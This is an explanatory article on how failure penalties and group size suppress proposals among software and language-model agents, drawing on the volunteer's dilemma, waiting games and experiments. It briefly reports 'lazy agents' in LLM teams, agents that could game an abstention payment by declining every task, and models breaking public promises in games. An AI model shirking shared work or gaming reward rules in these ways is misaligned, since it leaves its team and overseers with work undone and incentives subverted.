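# Why agents penalised for failed proposals stop proposing, and how to keep initiative worthwhile

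## Proposals, failure penalties and the option of staying silent

Groups that act on their members' suggestions often penalise the member whose suggestion fails. The penalty discourages reckless suggestions, but it can also discourage good ones, because a member who says nothing avoids the penalty and still benefits if somebody else speaks up.

In a simple example, a company has five software agents looking after a failing server. Any of them may propose a repair, and the company tries one repair per incident. If the repair works, all five agents gain 10 points, whoever proposed it. If it fails, the server's condition doesn't change and the agent that proposed the repair loses 12 points. An agent that stays silent loses no points. If each agent knows of a repair with a 60% chance of working, proposing it is clearly worthwhile for the group, whose expected gain is 0.6 × 50 = 30 points, or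 25.2 after subtracting the expected penalty. The proposer's own expected gain is only 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2 points. If a colleague proposes the same repair instead, the silent agent can expect 6 points without risking a penalty, so each agent would rather another one made the proposal.

The *proposer* is the agent that puts forward an action for the group to take, or makes the first attempt at it. If the group rejects the proposal or it turns out badly, the proposer receives a *failure penalty* L, which is 12 here. The 10 points that go to everyone are a *team reward*, a single reward signal that every agent in a team receives in full, whoever caused it. *Free-riding* means sharing in a benefit while leaving the burden or risk to others. Combining a shared reward with a personal penalty encourages free-riding.

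*Credit assignment* means working out how much each agent or action contributed to a shared result. This is trivial when one agent makes one repair, but harder when several agents work on the same job. *SYLVA* (Zhao, 2026), a design for a market in which AI services from different companies work together, gives the example of an invoice that passes through currency conversion, tariff calculation, an inventory check and payment. The tariff agent invents a figure, and the customer rejects the invoice. If the market fines all four agents, it punishes the accurate ones for another agent's error, which Zhao calls "blame collapse". SYLVA has at least three other agents rerun the disputed steps from a signed record of each step's input, so that only the agent at fault is fined. In Zhao's own tests, this cut false penalties on accurate agents by a factor of roughly 7 to 11.

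### Why designers charge for failure, and why silence is usually free

Proposals are easy to make, but a bad one can harm everyone else. On Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, somebody has to propose the result through a system called UMA before a bet can pay out. That person posts a bond, usually $750 according to Polymarket, and loses it if a challenger disputes the result and wins. UMA's *Setting custom bond and liveness parameters* explains that a large bond makes it more expensive to steal money through a false proposal, but also locks up good proposers' funds.

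A proposer earns only $2 for a result that nobody challenges, according to Polymarket Guide's *UMA Oracle*, so it takes 375 correct proposals to make up for one wrong one. Someone who proposed only for that fee would have to be right more than 99.7% of the time to break even. The guide therefore describes proposing as "a public good", meant for traders who want their own market settled and not for outsiders looking for profit.

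Even this penalty did not keep out bad proposals. Most disputed proposals come from first-time proposers, who often do not know the precedents, and a penalty has much less effect on people who don't suspect they are wrong than on people who know they might be. In August 2025, UMA added a whitelist of proposers to reduce low-quality or premature proposals (*Improving Oracle Efficiency with Managed Proposers*, 2025).

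Penalising silence as well would be difficult, because a repair that nobody proposed leaves no record. A failed repair has a date, a log entry and a name, but to penalise silence the company would have to show that a particular agent knew of a good repair and didn't propose it. Human organisations have the same problem. Ackoff (2006), in *A major mistake that managers make*, argued that organisations fail more often through what they did not do than through what they did, yet in many companies every senior manager wants someone else to take responsibility for whatever they try. The Systems Thinker's *Why Few Organizations Adopt Systems Thinking* attributes this partly to Western accounting systems, which record the things a firm should not have done but leave out the things it should have done. It concludes that managers who want to avoid disapproval do best by doing as little as possible.

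Designers can penalise silence once a particular participant has a duty to speak. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) describes a training scheme for teams of language models in which agents ask one another for missing information. An agent loses 0.10 for making an invalid request, such as asking for something already in its own briefing, and the same amount for leaving an answerable request pending. UMA similarly penalises token holders who fail to vote on a dispute. In both systems the designers know in advance who ought to respond, whereas in the repair case nobody has asked any particular agent for anything.

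There is also a good argument for not penalising silence, because an agent penalised as much for "I don't know" as for a wrong answer might as well guess. SYLVA therefore lets an agent decline a task outside its competence without penalty, and pays it 5% of the usual fee for having looked at the task. This created a loophole, because a useless agent could collect this payment by declining every task. In the version on a public test network, Zhao caps abstentions at 40% after three warm-up calls.

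### Four reasons for saying nothing

Suppose all five agents stay silent and the server goes down. Their silence has four possible explanations, the most obvious being that each agent left it to the others to make a proposal.

Perhaps the only repair available had a 10% chance of working and a 90% chance of wiping the backups, which would make each agent lose 20 points. The group's expected result is then 0.1 × 50 − 0.9 × 100 = −85 points. *Justified abstention* means withholding a proposal whose expected value to the group is negative, and any designer who wants failure penalties wants them to produce more of it.

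*Strategic silence* is the case from the opening. The repair is worth making for the group, but the proposer would bear the risk and others may act instead, so the agent waits. An agent alone with the server would propose, because it would expect to gain 1.2 points by proposing and nothing by staying silent. How often all five agents end up waiting depends on the size of the penalty and of the group. If the penalty L rises from 12 to 20, even a lone agent expects to lose 2 points by proposing, so it stays silent. The group still loses a good repair, but in this case only because L is too large.

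An agent can also learn to stay silent without calculating anything about its colleagues. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent learns which actions work by trying them. It receives a number after each action (the reward) and keeps a running estimate of how much reward that action tends to bring (the estimated action value). It usually picks the action with the highest estimate and occasionally tries another, which is called *exploration*. In one method that *Evolve Together, Fall into Place* (Hwang, Choi and Lee, 2026) tests on teams of language models, each agent keeps a bank of notes from past tasks and learns which ones to consult. The reward r is +1 if the task succeeds and −1 if it fails, and the estimate Q for each note used becomes 0.7Q + 0.3r. One selection in ten is random. If a note's estimate starts at zero, it drops to −0.3 after one failure and −0.51 after two. After five failures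 in a row it falls below −0.8, and the system stops retrieving the note.

When the action is "propose a repair" instead of the note, an agent whose first attempts failed estimates a negative value for proposing and a value of about zero for silence, so it stays silent. This is *learned silence*, which means no longer attempting an action because past attempts were punished. Bad luck is enough to start it, since two repairs that each have a 60% chance of working will both fail 16% of the time.

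The last possibility is that the agent never read the logs, so it has no repair to propose. Psychologists call this *lack of effort* social loafing when it happens in groups, and *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) reports "lazy agents" in teams of language models. Strategic silence is free-riding, and lack of effort can be too, but a strategically silent agent has done the work and is withholding the result.

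### Telling them apart

Missing contributions are frequent in failing teams, but counting them does not show whether an agent had nothing useful to add or held something back. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted the records of failed runs by what went wrong. Of 456 runs in which the agents communicated or deliberated badly, 186 fell under "low-signal contribution or non-participation", the largest category. It includes agents that abstained, returned a blank or repeated what others had said.

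To find the cause one has to change the situation and watch. The payoffs in the repair case give these predictions:

| Reason for silence | Lower the penalty | Remove the other four agents | Make contributions visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justified abstention | Still silent | Still silent | Still silent |
| Strategic silence | Proposes more often | Proposes | Little change, unless a reward or charge follows |
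| Learned silence | Still silent at first | Still silent | Still silent at first |
| Lack of effort | Little change | Works harder, if the group was the cause | Works harder, if anyone reacts to the record |

Lowering the penalty for failed proposals is the best way to distinguish strategic silence from laziness. An agent that has been withholding a repair will respond once proposing is safer, while one that never looked for a repair will still have nothing to submit. Removing the other agents is less informative because it can prompt both kinds of agent to act.

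Justified abstention and learned silence both persist under all three changes, at least in the short run, but they need opposite remedies. Telling them apart takes another test, in which the agent has to propose several times, without penalty, on a copy of the server. If its repairs work 60% of the time, the silence was left over from bad luck, and a learning agent's estimate should recover. If the backups disappear, the agent was right to keep quiet. SYLVA has a similar mechanism built in, which gives the job to a randomly chosen agent with little track record in 3% to 10% of cases, so that a newly corrected agent gets a trial. Real agents may well have two reasons for silence at once, in which case any of these tests will show a partial response at most.

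### A team that files proposals for review

In AGORA, a system built by Hwang and colleagues, teams of language-model agents answer research questions, work on large codebases and extract figures from documents. Between batches of tasks, the agents may formally propose adding or removing a role, changing a colleague's instructions, or amending the team's written rules. One agent, the chairman, receives each task, calls on the others and submits the answer.

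The researchers compared four sets of social rules. Under "collaboration", and in a baseline with no social rules, every agent may propose. Under "conformity" and "competition", only the chairman may propose, and the other agents can send it suggestions.

Collaboration and competition both include peer review. A proposal passes review once more than half of the proposer's teammates who took part in the task have commented on it, whether or not they approve. If too few comment, the proposal still passes 180 seconds after its last edit, so silent reviewers can delay it but not block it. The system records that they did not respond.

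At the end of the round, the chairman decides which proposals go forward. Under collaboration, the chairman's model sorts the reviews into support, opposition and neutral, counting a non-response as neutral. It drops a proposal only if opposition outnumbers support, so a proposal survives a tie or a complete absence of reviews. Under competition, the chairman reads the reviews and decides alone. At most two changes of role and two bundles of edits go forward. The old team and the changed team then solve the same 20 problems, and the system undoes the changes if the new team does clearly worse. If the old team solved 10, for example, the system undoes the changes when the new team solves 8 or fewer. The credit-assignment problem arises here too, because the system keeps or undoes all the changes together and can therefore reject a good proposal because of a bad one.

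AGORA's rules contain no failure penalty. When a change is rejected, the team loses the change, but the agent that proposed it loses no points. Even under competition, where the top-scoring agent takes the chair, scores depend on how tasks went and not on what happened to anyone's proposals. If anything, staying silent requires slightly more justification than proposing. The chairman may skip proposing only when the team has sent no suggestions and it can see no improvement itself, and it must give a specific reason. If AGORA penalised agents for reverted changes and dropped the requirement to give a reason, it would look a lot like the case of the five agents and their server.

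Its results also suggest that a quiet agent is not always a loss. In one mixed team working on web research questions, competition made the strongest agent the chair, and most of the others stopped taking part. The average number of active agents per session fell from 2.76 to 1.38, while the success rate rose from 48.3% to 74.2%. However, withdrawing from the work is different from withholding a proposal. Hwang and colleagues also ran the evolution only once per condition, and they note that busy servers may have slowed the teams with more active members.

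## How a penalty and the presence of others together suppress proposals

When every agent would rather a colleague took the risk of proposing, game theory can be used to calculate how often nobody proposes and how that changes with the penalty and group size.

### The volunteer's dilemma

Economists and sociologists usually analyse this kind of standoff with the *volunteer's dilemma*, a game in which everyone benefits if anyone volunteers, but each player would prefer that someone else did. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) describes a group of n players who each decide, without consulting the others, whether to volunteer. Each volunteer bears a cost K. If at least one player volunteers, everyone receives a benefit U, which is larger than K. Otherwise, nobody receives anything. A player who is sure that someone else will volunteer should therefore hold back, and a player who is sure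 that nobody else will should volunteer.

When nothing distinguishes the players, game theorists look for a *symmetric equilibrium*, in which everyone volunteers with the same probability q and nobody could do better by changing only their own choice. Players will randomise only if both options pay equally well. Volunteering always pays U − K. Holding back pays U, except when all n − 1 others hold back too, which happens with probability (1 − q)^(n−1). The options are equally good when (1 − q)^(n−1) = K/U, and solving for q gives Diekmann's formula:

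q = 1 − (K/U)^(1/(n−1))

If volunteering costs half the benefit, each player volunteers 50% of the time in a pair and 16% of the time in a group of five. The chance that anyone volunteers also falls, from 75% to 58%, even though more people could help. On average, each player gets only U − K, the benefit minus the cost, which they could have had by always volunteering.

Psychologists had already found that people are less likely to help in an emergency when others could help too. One of their explanations for this *bystander effect* is *diffusion of responsibility*, meaning that each bystander feels less responsible when others are present. *The Volunteer's Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect* (Campos-Mercade, 2020) distinguishes this feeling from the calculation in Diekmann's game. Someone who feels less responsible is no longer willing to make the sacrifice that helping requires, whereas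 a player who stays silent strategically is willing to make it but hopes that another player will do so first.

### When the attempt can fail

In Diekmann's game, a volunteer always succeeds and always incurs a loss. The following illustrative model adapts the game to proposers, who may fail and are penalised only when they do.

Each of n agents decides at the same moment whether to propose a repair. Each proposal works with probability p, independently of the others, and the group tries all of them (in the server example it could try only one). If at least one works, every agent gains B, and further successes add nothing. An agent whose proposal fails loses L, even if another agent's proposal works.

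A lone agent can expect to gain pB and lose (1 − p)L, so it proposes if pB > (1 − p)L. Once it has colleagues, its proposal makes a difference only if none of them comes up with a working repair. If each colleague proposes with probability q, any one of them supplies a working repair with probability pq, and all n − 1 fail to do so with probability (1 − pq)^(n−1). The expected gain from proposing therefore shrinks to pB(1 − pq)^(n−1), while the expected penalty stays at (1 − p)L. In the symmetric equilibrium the gain and the penalty balance:

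(1 − pq)^(n−1) = (1 − p)L / (pB)

This is Diekmann's condition with the expected penalty in place of K, the expected gain in place of U, and pq in place of q. Nobody proposes if the right-hand side reaches 1, and everybody does if it is below (1 − p)^(n−1).

Suppose p = 0.6, B = 10 and L = 9. A lone agent expects 6 − 3.6 = 2.4 points from proposing, so it proposes, and it fails 40% of the time. The right-hand side of the condition is 3.6/6 = 0.6. With five agents, (1 − 0.6q)^4 = 0.6, so each agent proposes with probability q of about 0.20. The probability that the group has no working repair is (1 − 0.6q)^5, or about 53%. With ten agents, q drops to 0.09 and the group fails about 57% of the time. The failure rate rises towards 60% as the group grows.

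The table gives the chance that the group ends up without a working repair, for other penalties and group sizes. It assumes that an agent with nothing to gain from proposing stays silent.

| Penalty L | 1 agent | 2 agents | 5 agents | 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 16% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 3 | 40% | 16% | 13% | 17% |
| 9 | 40% | 36% | 53% | 57% |
| 12 | 40% | 64% | 76% | 78% |
| 15 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

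Without a penalty, extra agents only help. A lone agent behaves the same way at every penalty below 15. At L = 15, the expected penalty is 6 points, which equals the expected gain, and nobody proposes. Between 0 and 15, the damage depends on both the penalty and the number of agents. Adding a second agent helps slightly at L = 9 but makes failure much more likely at L = 12.

These figures probably overstate how well the larger groups do, because they assume that each agent would propose a different repair. Agents that run on the same language model and read the same logs may well think of the same one. In that case a second proposal adds nothing, and at L = 9 each of the five agents proposes only 12% of the time and the group fails about 72% of the time.

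### How many agents should propose

A planner who could decide how many of the five agents propose at L = 9, and who counted the penalties as real losses, would choose three. Each proposal incurs an average penalty of 3.6 points, so if m agents propose, the group's expected total is 50 × (1 − 0.4^m) − 3.6m points. That is 26.4 points for one proposer, 34.8 for two, 36 for three and 34.3 for four. With three proposers, the group would fail 6.4% of the time. In the symmetric equilibrium, the five agents together expect 20 points. If the penalties are only a transfer, such as a fine that the company keeps, the organisation loses nothing from them and the planner would have all five agents propose.

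The agents can do better than 20 points without a planner if they stop behaving identically. Suppose everyone knows that one particular agent always proposes. A second proposal would then matter only in the 40% of cases where that agent's repair fails, so it would add 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 points to the second agent's expected gain, less than the expected penalty of 3.6. The other four agents therefore stay silent. Knowing this, the designated agent does best by proposing. This is also an equilibrium, with exactly one proposer and a failure rate of 40%.

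The agents will find it hard to agree on which of them should propose, since the proposer expects 2.4 points and each silent colleague expects 6. Even if they agree, the group gets one proposal when it should have three. A third proposal matters only if the other two fail, which happens 16% of the time, so three agents would keep proposing only if the penalty L were 2.4 or less.

*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) formally defines diffusion of responsibility as a situation in which two or more agents are responsible for the same outcome.

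In the paper's example, a river's fish die only if two factories both pollute it, so either factory could have saved them. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), a study of teams of language models, concludes that giving one agent authority over the outcome can prevent diffusion of responsibility. Splitting the cost of volunteering may also help, since Weesie and Franzen, in *Cost Sharing in a Volunteer's Dilemma*, predict more volunteering when the volunteers share it equally.

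### Jobs that need more than one contribution

Diekmann's game needs only one volunteer, but many jobs need more work than any one agent is willing to do. Agents can abandon such a job even when sharing the work would leave them all much better off than failing. Schiavone, Cohen and McIlraith (2025), in *It's Rational for AI Agents to Procrastinate*, study this using a labour game. A team has a fixed number of time steps to complete U units of work. An agent receives a small penalty for each unit it does, and every agent receives a larger penalty if the team misses the deadline. An agent's *labour capacity* is the larger penalty divided by the smaller, which is the number of units at which doing the work is as bad for the agent as letting the job fail.

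Suppose each agent loses 10 points if a job fails and 2 points for each unit of work it does, which gives it a capacity of five units. Two such agents could finish an eight-unit job by doing four units each, and each would lose 8 points instead of 10. In Schiavone and colleagues' analysis, neither starts. An agent that knows nothing about its partner's incentives won't do work that would be wasted if the partner never joined in, and the partner reasons the same way. Only agents willing to do the whole job alone ever begin, and they wait as long as the deadline allows.

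Schiavone and colleagues also trained four agents by reinforcement learning to play the game. Two had enough capacity for the whole job and two did not. The stronger agents each did about half the work, while the weaker ones did very little, even though all four were penalised if the job failed. When the researchers cut the penalty for each agent's first unit of work by 90%, the weaker agents contributed more.

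The theory's prediction that agents won't start jobs too big for any one of them depends on how pessimistic they are. If they assume that their partners will help whenever it could be worthwhile, they do start such jobs. Still, the game shows that penalising everyone for a failed job does not by itself make anyone willing to start.

### Equal and unequal players

People behave only partly as Diekmann's formula predicts. In *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement* (Przepiorka and Diekmann, 2018), 252 students played a game about theft. In each round, one player could take 50 units of money from each of the two or five others in the group. Any victim could then pay 25 units to recover everyone's money. The researchers reshuffled the groups after every round so that nobody could build a reputation.

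With a cost of half the benefit, the formula predicts that each victim acts 50% of the time in pairs and 16% of the time in fives. The students acted 47% and 24% of the time. Individual willingness clearly fell in the larger groups, but the chance that at least one victim acted did not fall significantly, because the additional people made up for it. If the victims decided independently, rates of 47% and 24% would produce at least one volunteer about 72% of the time in pairs and 75% in fives.

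In other sessions, one "strong" victim paid 25 units to act and the others paid 35. The strong victim acted 88% of the time in pairs and 73% in groups of five, and the others mostly left it to that person. By the last five of the 15 rounds, the gap had narrowed, with rates of 90% and 84%. Groups with a strong member also recovered their money more often than groups of equals. A 10-unit difference in cost was enough for the students to settle on the one-volunteer equilibrium without talking to each other.

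Przepiorka and Diekmann leave open whether the lower cost motivated the strong player or merely singled that player out. If being singled out is enough, someone designing a team of agents could get the same result by labelling one agent, without changing the penalties.

### Why large groups still find a volunteer

The theft experiment is typical in this respect. According to *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025), experiments generally confirm that individuals volunteer less in larger groups, but usually fail to find that larger groups are less likely to have a volunteer. Goeree, Holt and Smith's *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma* (2017) also found that individuals volunteered less in larger groups, but those groups were more likely to produce the benefit.

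Campos-Mercade found the same split in an experiment where one participant, the victim, lost money steadily until a bystander paid a fixed cost to stop the loss. The bystanders knew exactly how much help the victim needed, so doubt about whether it was an emergency could not have held them back. With one bystander, most people helped at once. With two or four, each bystander helped later and was less likely to help at all, as the volunteer's dilemma predicts. But victims got help sooner and more often when there were more bystanders.

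This happens because people differ in their willingness to help. About 30% of Campos-Mercade's participants never helped, whatever the size of the group. If 30% of people are like that, a lone bystander has a 30% chance of being unwilling to help, but the chance that four bystanders are all unwilling is below 1%.

Some people also want to be the one who helps. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, put participants in groups of two to eight and gave $10 to all but one member. Any of the others could volunteer to give up $1 or $4, depending on the session, so that this member would get the rest of $10. Only the first volunteer paid. Participants had 30 seconds to decide and could tick a box to volunteer at the first possible instant, which makes sense only for someone who wants to be the one who pays.

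Raising the cost from $1 to $4 reduced the proportion of participants who ticked it from 22% to 15% when donors were anonymous, and from 36% to 19% when the researchers announced who had paid. The higher cost also roughly doubled the proportion who would not help even as the only possible donor, from 21% to 40% in the anonymous sessions.

A small minority of eager volunteers is enough to reverse the effect of group size. If 15% of people always volunteer, a random group of five contains at least one of them 56% of the time, and a group of 30 does 99% of the time. The symmetric equilibrium leaves this out because it assumes everyone has the same costs and motives. That assumption is more reasonable for five copies of one software agent than for five people.

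### Teams of 3, 30 and 300

The result that fits the theory least well comes from a real online labour market. In *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*, Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025) advertised an ordinary job on a German crowdsourcing site. Workers earned €0.90 for rating 30 forum comments, including whether they contained hate speech. They then learned that their team needed one volunteer to rate another 30. If anyone volunteered, each team member would receive another €0.90, and extra volunteers would not increase the bonus. The researchers randomly assigned workers to teams of 3, 30 or 300, and 2,142 people finished the study, including those in two comparison groups without a shared bonus.

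The comparison groups show that the workers responded to incentives. When the €0.90 went only to people who did the extra work, 68.4% agreed to do it. With no bonus, 27.1% did. In the teams, where a worker could collect the bonus without doing anything, 53.1% agreed overall, and some people were evidently willing to leave the job to a colleague.

Team size, though, made no detectable difference. Volunteering rates for all three team sizes were between 51% and 55%, and between 52% and 55% in a replication with 2,733 participants. If the cost ratio in Diekmann's formula is set to produce 53% volunteering in teams of three, however, the formula predicts about 5% in teams of 30 and 0.5% in teams of 300. At the observed rates, about 160 people in a team of 300 would have volunteered when only one was needed.

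Confusion doesn't seem to be the reason, since 93% of the workers correctly recalled their team's size. Hillenbrand and colleagues point instead to *conditional volunteering*, in which people are more likely to volunteer when they expect others to. They asked workers how likely it was that somebody else on the team would volunteer, and each additional percentage point of confidence went with a 0.5-point higher chance of volunteering. Theory predicts the opposite, because anyone confident of a volunteer should hold back. The researchers suggest that people did not want to seem selfish, to themselves or to the employer, when they thought others were volunteering.

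Causation may also run the other way, with people who have decided to volunteer assuming that others will too. Krueger, Ullrich and Chen (2016), in *Expectations and Decisions in the Volunteer's Dilemma*, found that people tend to expect others to choose as they do. When Krueger and colleagues changed those expectations experimentally, participants became more likely to do the opposite of what they expected from the other player, as the theory predicts, but the shift was less than it predicts. Hillenbrand and colleagues acknowledge that they measured beliefs but did not manipulate them, so conditional volunteering remains a plausible explanation, not an established one.

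Volunteering may also depend on whether the work will be used. In a further experiment with 338 people, Hillenbrand and colleagues told some workers that researchers would use the extra ratings and told others that nobody would. When the ratings had a use, volunteering was 72.7% in teams of three and 64.1% in teams of 30, a difference that was not statistically significant. When they had no use, there was a statistically significant drop, from 71.9% to 55.1%. But each condition had only about 85 people, so the difference between the 9-point and 17-point drops could easily be chance. Even 55% is about ten times what the formula would give for a team of 30.

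Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, found a similar pattern in the laboratory. People played the game once in groups of 3 to about 100, and a higher cost reduced volunteering only in the smallest groups.

These results undermine the model's predictions of what people will do in large teams. They are weaker evidence against its account of the incentives, because the workers still volunteered less when a colleague could earn the bonus for them. The model could explain the remaining results if some agents had a personal reason to act. In the example with L = 9, an agent that valued making a proposal at more than 3.6 points would propose no matter how many colleagues it had.

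It is less clear whether such motives would persist if failure were penalised. In all of these experiments, volunteers paid a known cost and were certain to produce the benefit. Hillenbrand and colleagues also assured workers that their decision would not affect their rating on the site. Someone who volunteers in order to look helpful may hesitate more if the attempt could fail publicly and cost them money. A fair test would charge only the volunteers whose attempts failed, and vary the size of the group.

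### Language-model agents

Software agents might follow the incentives more closely, because they have no reputation to protect unless their training or instructions give them a reason to act as if they did. Malenfant (2026) tested this in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* with a game in which an agent can either answer an easy question of its own, worth 0.35 points, or spend points to look up a hidden danger that threatens another agent. In one version, Malenfant scripted the partner's moves so that the lookup always earned the team 1 point, and varied how many points the lookup took and what share of the team's point went to the agent that made it.

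At a price of 0.10, for example, the lookup costs the agent 0.45 points in all, counting the answer it gives up. The lookup is worthwhile for the team, but the agent gains only if it receives more than 45% of the team's point. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol followed this boundary almost exactly, never paying when the lookup would leave it 0.05 points worse off and always paying when it would end up 0.05 points better off. Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra did nearly the same, paying in 0 of 405 decisions just below the boundary and 404 of 405 just above it.

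Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 paid for the lookup in 97.9% of the decisions where doing so left it worse off, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 46.3%. Both answered every question about the payoffs correctly, so they had not misread the incentives. In their written explanations, they sometimes acknowledged the loss and put the other agent's safety first.

Fable 5 was much less generous in the full game, where there was no scripted partner and the agents had to look up the danger, post a warning and act on it. It looked up the danger in 55.6% of cases when the lookup was free and in 5.6% when it cost 0.15. Sol did the opposite. By Malenfant's calculation, a self-interested agent would stop paying once the price passed 0.15, but Sol still paid 70% of the time at 0.30. At that price, two agents that both look things up do no better than two that both keep to their own questions. How willing a model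 is to pay to help its team in one setting is therefore a poor guide to what it will do in another.

This result suggests that the repair model's calculation is realistic for some current systems, although it doesn't test failure penalties either, because Malenfant's lookup has a fixed price. An agent that behaved as Sol did with the scripted partner would presumably stop proposing once the expected penalty exceeded its own expected gain, even if the group stood to gain far more.

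There is less evidence on group size. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) tested nine language models that made public promises before playing several games, including a volunteer's dilemma with 3 to 10 players. In that game, the models broke their promises 35% to 41% of the time, with no trend as the group grew, but this does not show that they volunteered at a steady rate. Despite its title, *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) measures whether models go along with others' answers instead of working out their own.

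Two other test suites include the volunteer's dilemma itself, with payoffs that allow a direct comparison with Diekmann's formula. *M3-BENCH* (2026) has five agents play ten rounds with a benefit of 8 and a cost of 3. For these values, the formula gives a 22% chance that each agent volunteers and a 29% chance that nobody does. *Coopshift* (2026) has three players face costs from 12.5% to 87.5% of the benefit. Under the formula, each player's chance of volunteering falls from 65% to 6% as the cost rises over that range.

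Even a close match with those figures would not by itself show that the agents were responding to the stakes. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) points out that when every player is a copy of the same model, an agent that responds to the stakes can produce the same pattern of play as one that follows a fixed rule. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change the partners' behaviour as well as the payoffs, as Malenfant did by scripting one side of the game.

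## Waiting for someone else to take the first risk

So far, every agent has had to decide at the same moment. Agents in a real team can usually wait to see what their colleagues do, and waiting can be good for the group. The five agents with a penalty of L = 9 each know a different repair with a 60% chance of working. When they had to decide at once, the best plan was to make three proposals, for an expected total of 36 points. If they try one repair at a time and stop at the first success, the expected total rises to 43.5 points, because no agent risks a penalty once the server is working.

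The agents won't follow this plan if left to themselves. Suppose each gets one turn to propose, in a fixed order. If the server is still down at the last turn, the fifth agent proposes, since it expects 2.4 points from proposing and nothing from passing. The fourth agent can therefore expect 6 points if it passes. If it proposes, it expects 2.4 points from its own repair, plus 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 from the chance that its repair fails and the fifth agent tries, for a total of 4.8. So it passes, and the first three agents pass for the same reason. The group makes only one attempt, on the last turn, and that attempt fails 40% of the time.

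### Waiting contests

Without a fixed order, each agent waits for another to act first, which economists call a *war of attrition*. Bliss and Nalebuff (1984), in *Dragon-slaying and ballroom dancing*, analysed a group in which everyone benefits equally once any member acts, but each member has a different cost of acting and knows only its own. In equilibrium, members with higher costs wait longer, so the member with the lowest cost eventually acts.

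In a simple version of this contest, an outage costs every agent 1 point a minute until one of them acts. The agent that acts bears a cost c, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 points. Waiting another minute costs an agent 1 point, but it saves c points if a colleague acts in that minute. The agent should therefore keep waiting while the chance of a colleague acting in the next minute is above 1/c, and act when it falls to that level. If all n agents reason this way, an agent with cost c waits

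(n − 1) × [10 ln(10/(10 − c)) − c] minutes.

With one colleague, an agent that would lose 2 by acting waits 14 seconds, and an agent that would lose 8 waits about 8 minutes. With four colleagues, the first waits 56 seconds and the second waits 32 minutes. Each agent waits longer in a larger group, but a larger group is more likely to include an agent that would lose very little by acting. So the average time before somebody acts falls from 100 seconds in a pair to 80 seconds in a group of five and 49 seconds in a group of ten.

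### When waiting puts the right agent first

A waiting contest can be useful when agents hold back mainly because they risk a penalty. With a penalty of L = 12 points, an agent that is 95% sure of its repair expects to lose 0.6 points, while an agent that is 60% sure expects to lose 4.8. The better-informed agent therefore proposes sooner, and the group gets the better repair without anyone comparing what the agents know.

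The agents can easily lose more by waiting than they gain from having the agent with the lowest cost act. In the example with costs from 0 to 10, the agent that acts in a group of five has an average cost of 1.7 points, but the five agents together lose another 6.7 points while they wait. Picking an agent at random and making it act immediately would lose only 5 points on average. Doubling the loss from each minute of the outage doesn't help, because the agents wait half as long and lose the same total.

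In this model, the group's expected loss is always n times the expected lowest cost. The contest therefore beats a random choice when most agents have a low cost of acting, a few have a very high one, and nobody else can tell which. If each of the five agents has an 80% chance of a cost of 1 and a 20% chance of a cost of 50, the group loses about 5.1 points on average with the contest and 10.8 with a random choice.

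Waiting also means that the agent that goes first tends to be the most confident one, which is not always the best informed. Like Polymarket's first-time proposers, it may go first only because it doesn't suspect it is wrong.

### What a failed attempt is worth

Agents may also wait because they can learn from a colleague's attempt. Suppose the server has one of two faults, with probabilities of 60% and 40%, and each needs a different repair. If an agent tries the repair for the more likely fault and the failure is recorded, everyone knows that the other repair will work. Without that record, a colleague might try the same repair again.

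A failed attempt helps the whole group, but only the agent that made it is penalised. With L = 9 and a second attempt allowed, the first proposer's expected score is 10 − 0.4 × 9 = 6.4 points, while an agent that waits can expect the full 10.

Economists study this problem as *strategic experimentation*, which Bolton and Harris first analysed in 1999. Later work most often builds on the version in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005). A *bandit*, named after the slot machine, is a choice between options with unknown payoffs. Each of n agents divides its time between a safe option, which pays s per second, and a risky one, which is either good for everyone or bad for everyone. A bad risky option never pays, while a good one pays a lump sum h at random moments, λ times a second on average. The good option's average pay per second is therefore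 g = λh, which is more than s. The agents see one another's choices and results.

Keller and colleagues give the example of health authorities testing a new drug. One cure proves that the drug works, and every authority adopts it. Without a cure, they all gradually become more pessimistic. The question is how low p, the probability they assign to the drug working, should fall before they stop testing it.

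### When to stop trying

At belief p, the risky option pays gp per second on average, so each second of trying it costs s − gp in lost safe pay. In return, there is a chance λp of a success. A success lets the agent earn g instead of s from then on, which is worth (g − s)/r, where r is the rate at which the agent discounts the future. A lone agent should stop when the cost equals the expected benefit, s − gp = λp(g − s)/r, or

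p₁ = rs / [(r + λ)(g − s) + rs].

In a group of n agents that want to maximise their joint payoff, a success is worth (g − s)/r to each of them. The benefit of a trial is therefore n times as large, and the group should stop at

pₙ = rs / [(r + nλ)(g − s) + rs].

Hoelzemann and Klein (2021), in *Bandits in the lab*, ran an experiment with s = 10, h = 2,500 and λ = 1/100, which makes g = 25. Their games had a 1 in 120 chance of ending each second, which plays the part of r, and players started with p = 50%. A success was therefore worth 15 × 120 = 1,800 points to each player. The formulas give these results for a game that lasts long enough to reach the stopping point:

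| | Trials stop when p falls to | Total time spent on failed trials | Chance of giving up on a good option |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 23.3% | 119 seconds | 30% |
| Two agents cooperating | 16.4% | 163 seconds | 20% |
| Three agents cooperating | 12.7% | 193 seconds | 14% |

Hoelzemann and Klein list lower stopping points for the cooperating groups, 10.3% and 5.4%, but these don't match their formula. The discrepancy does not affect their comparisons of how people behaved.

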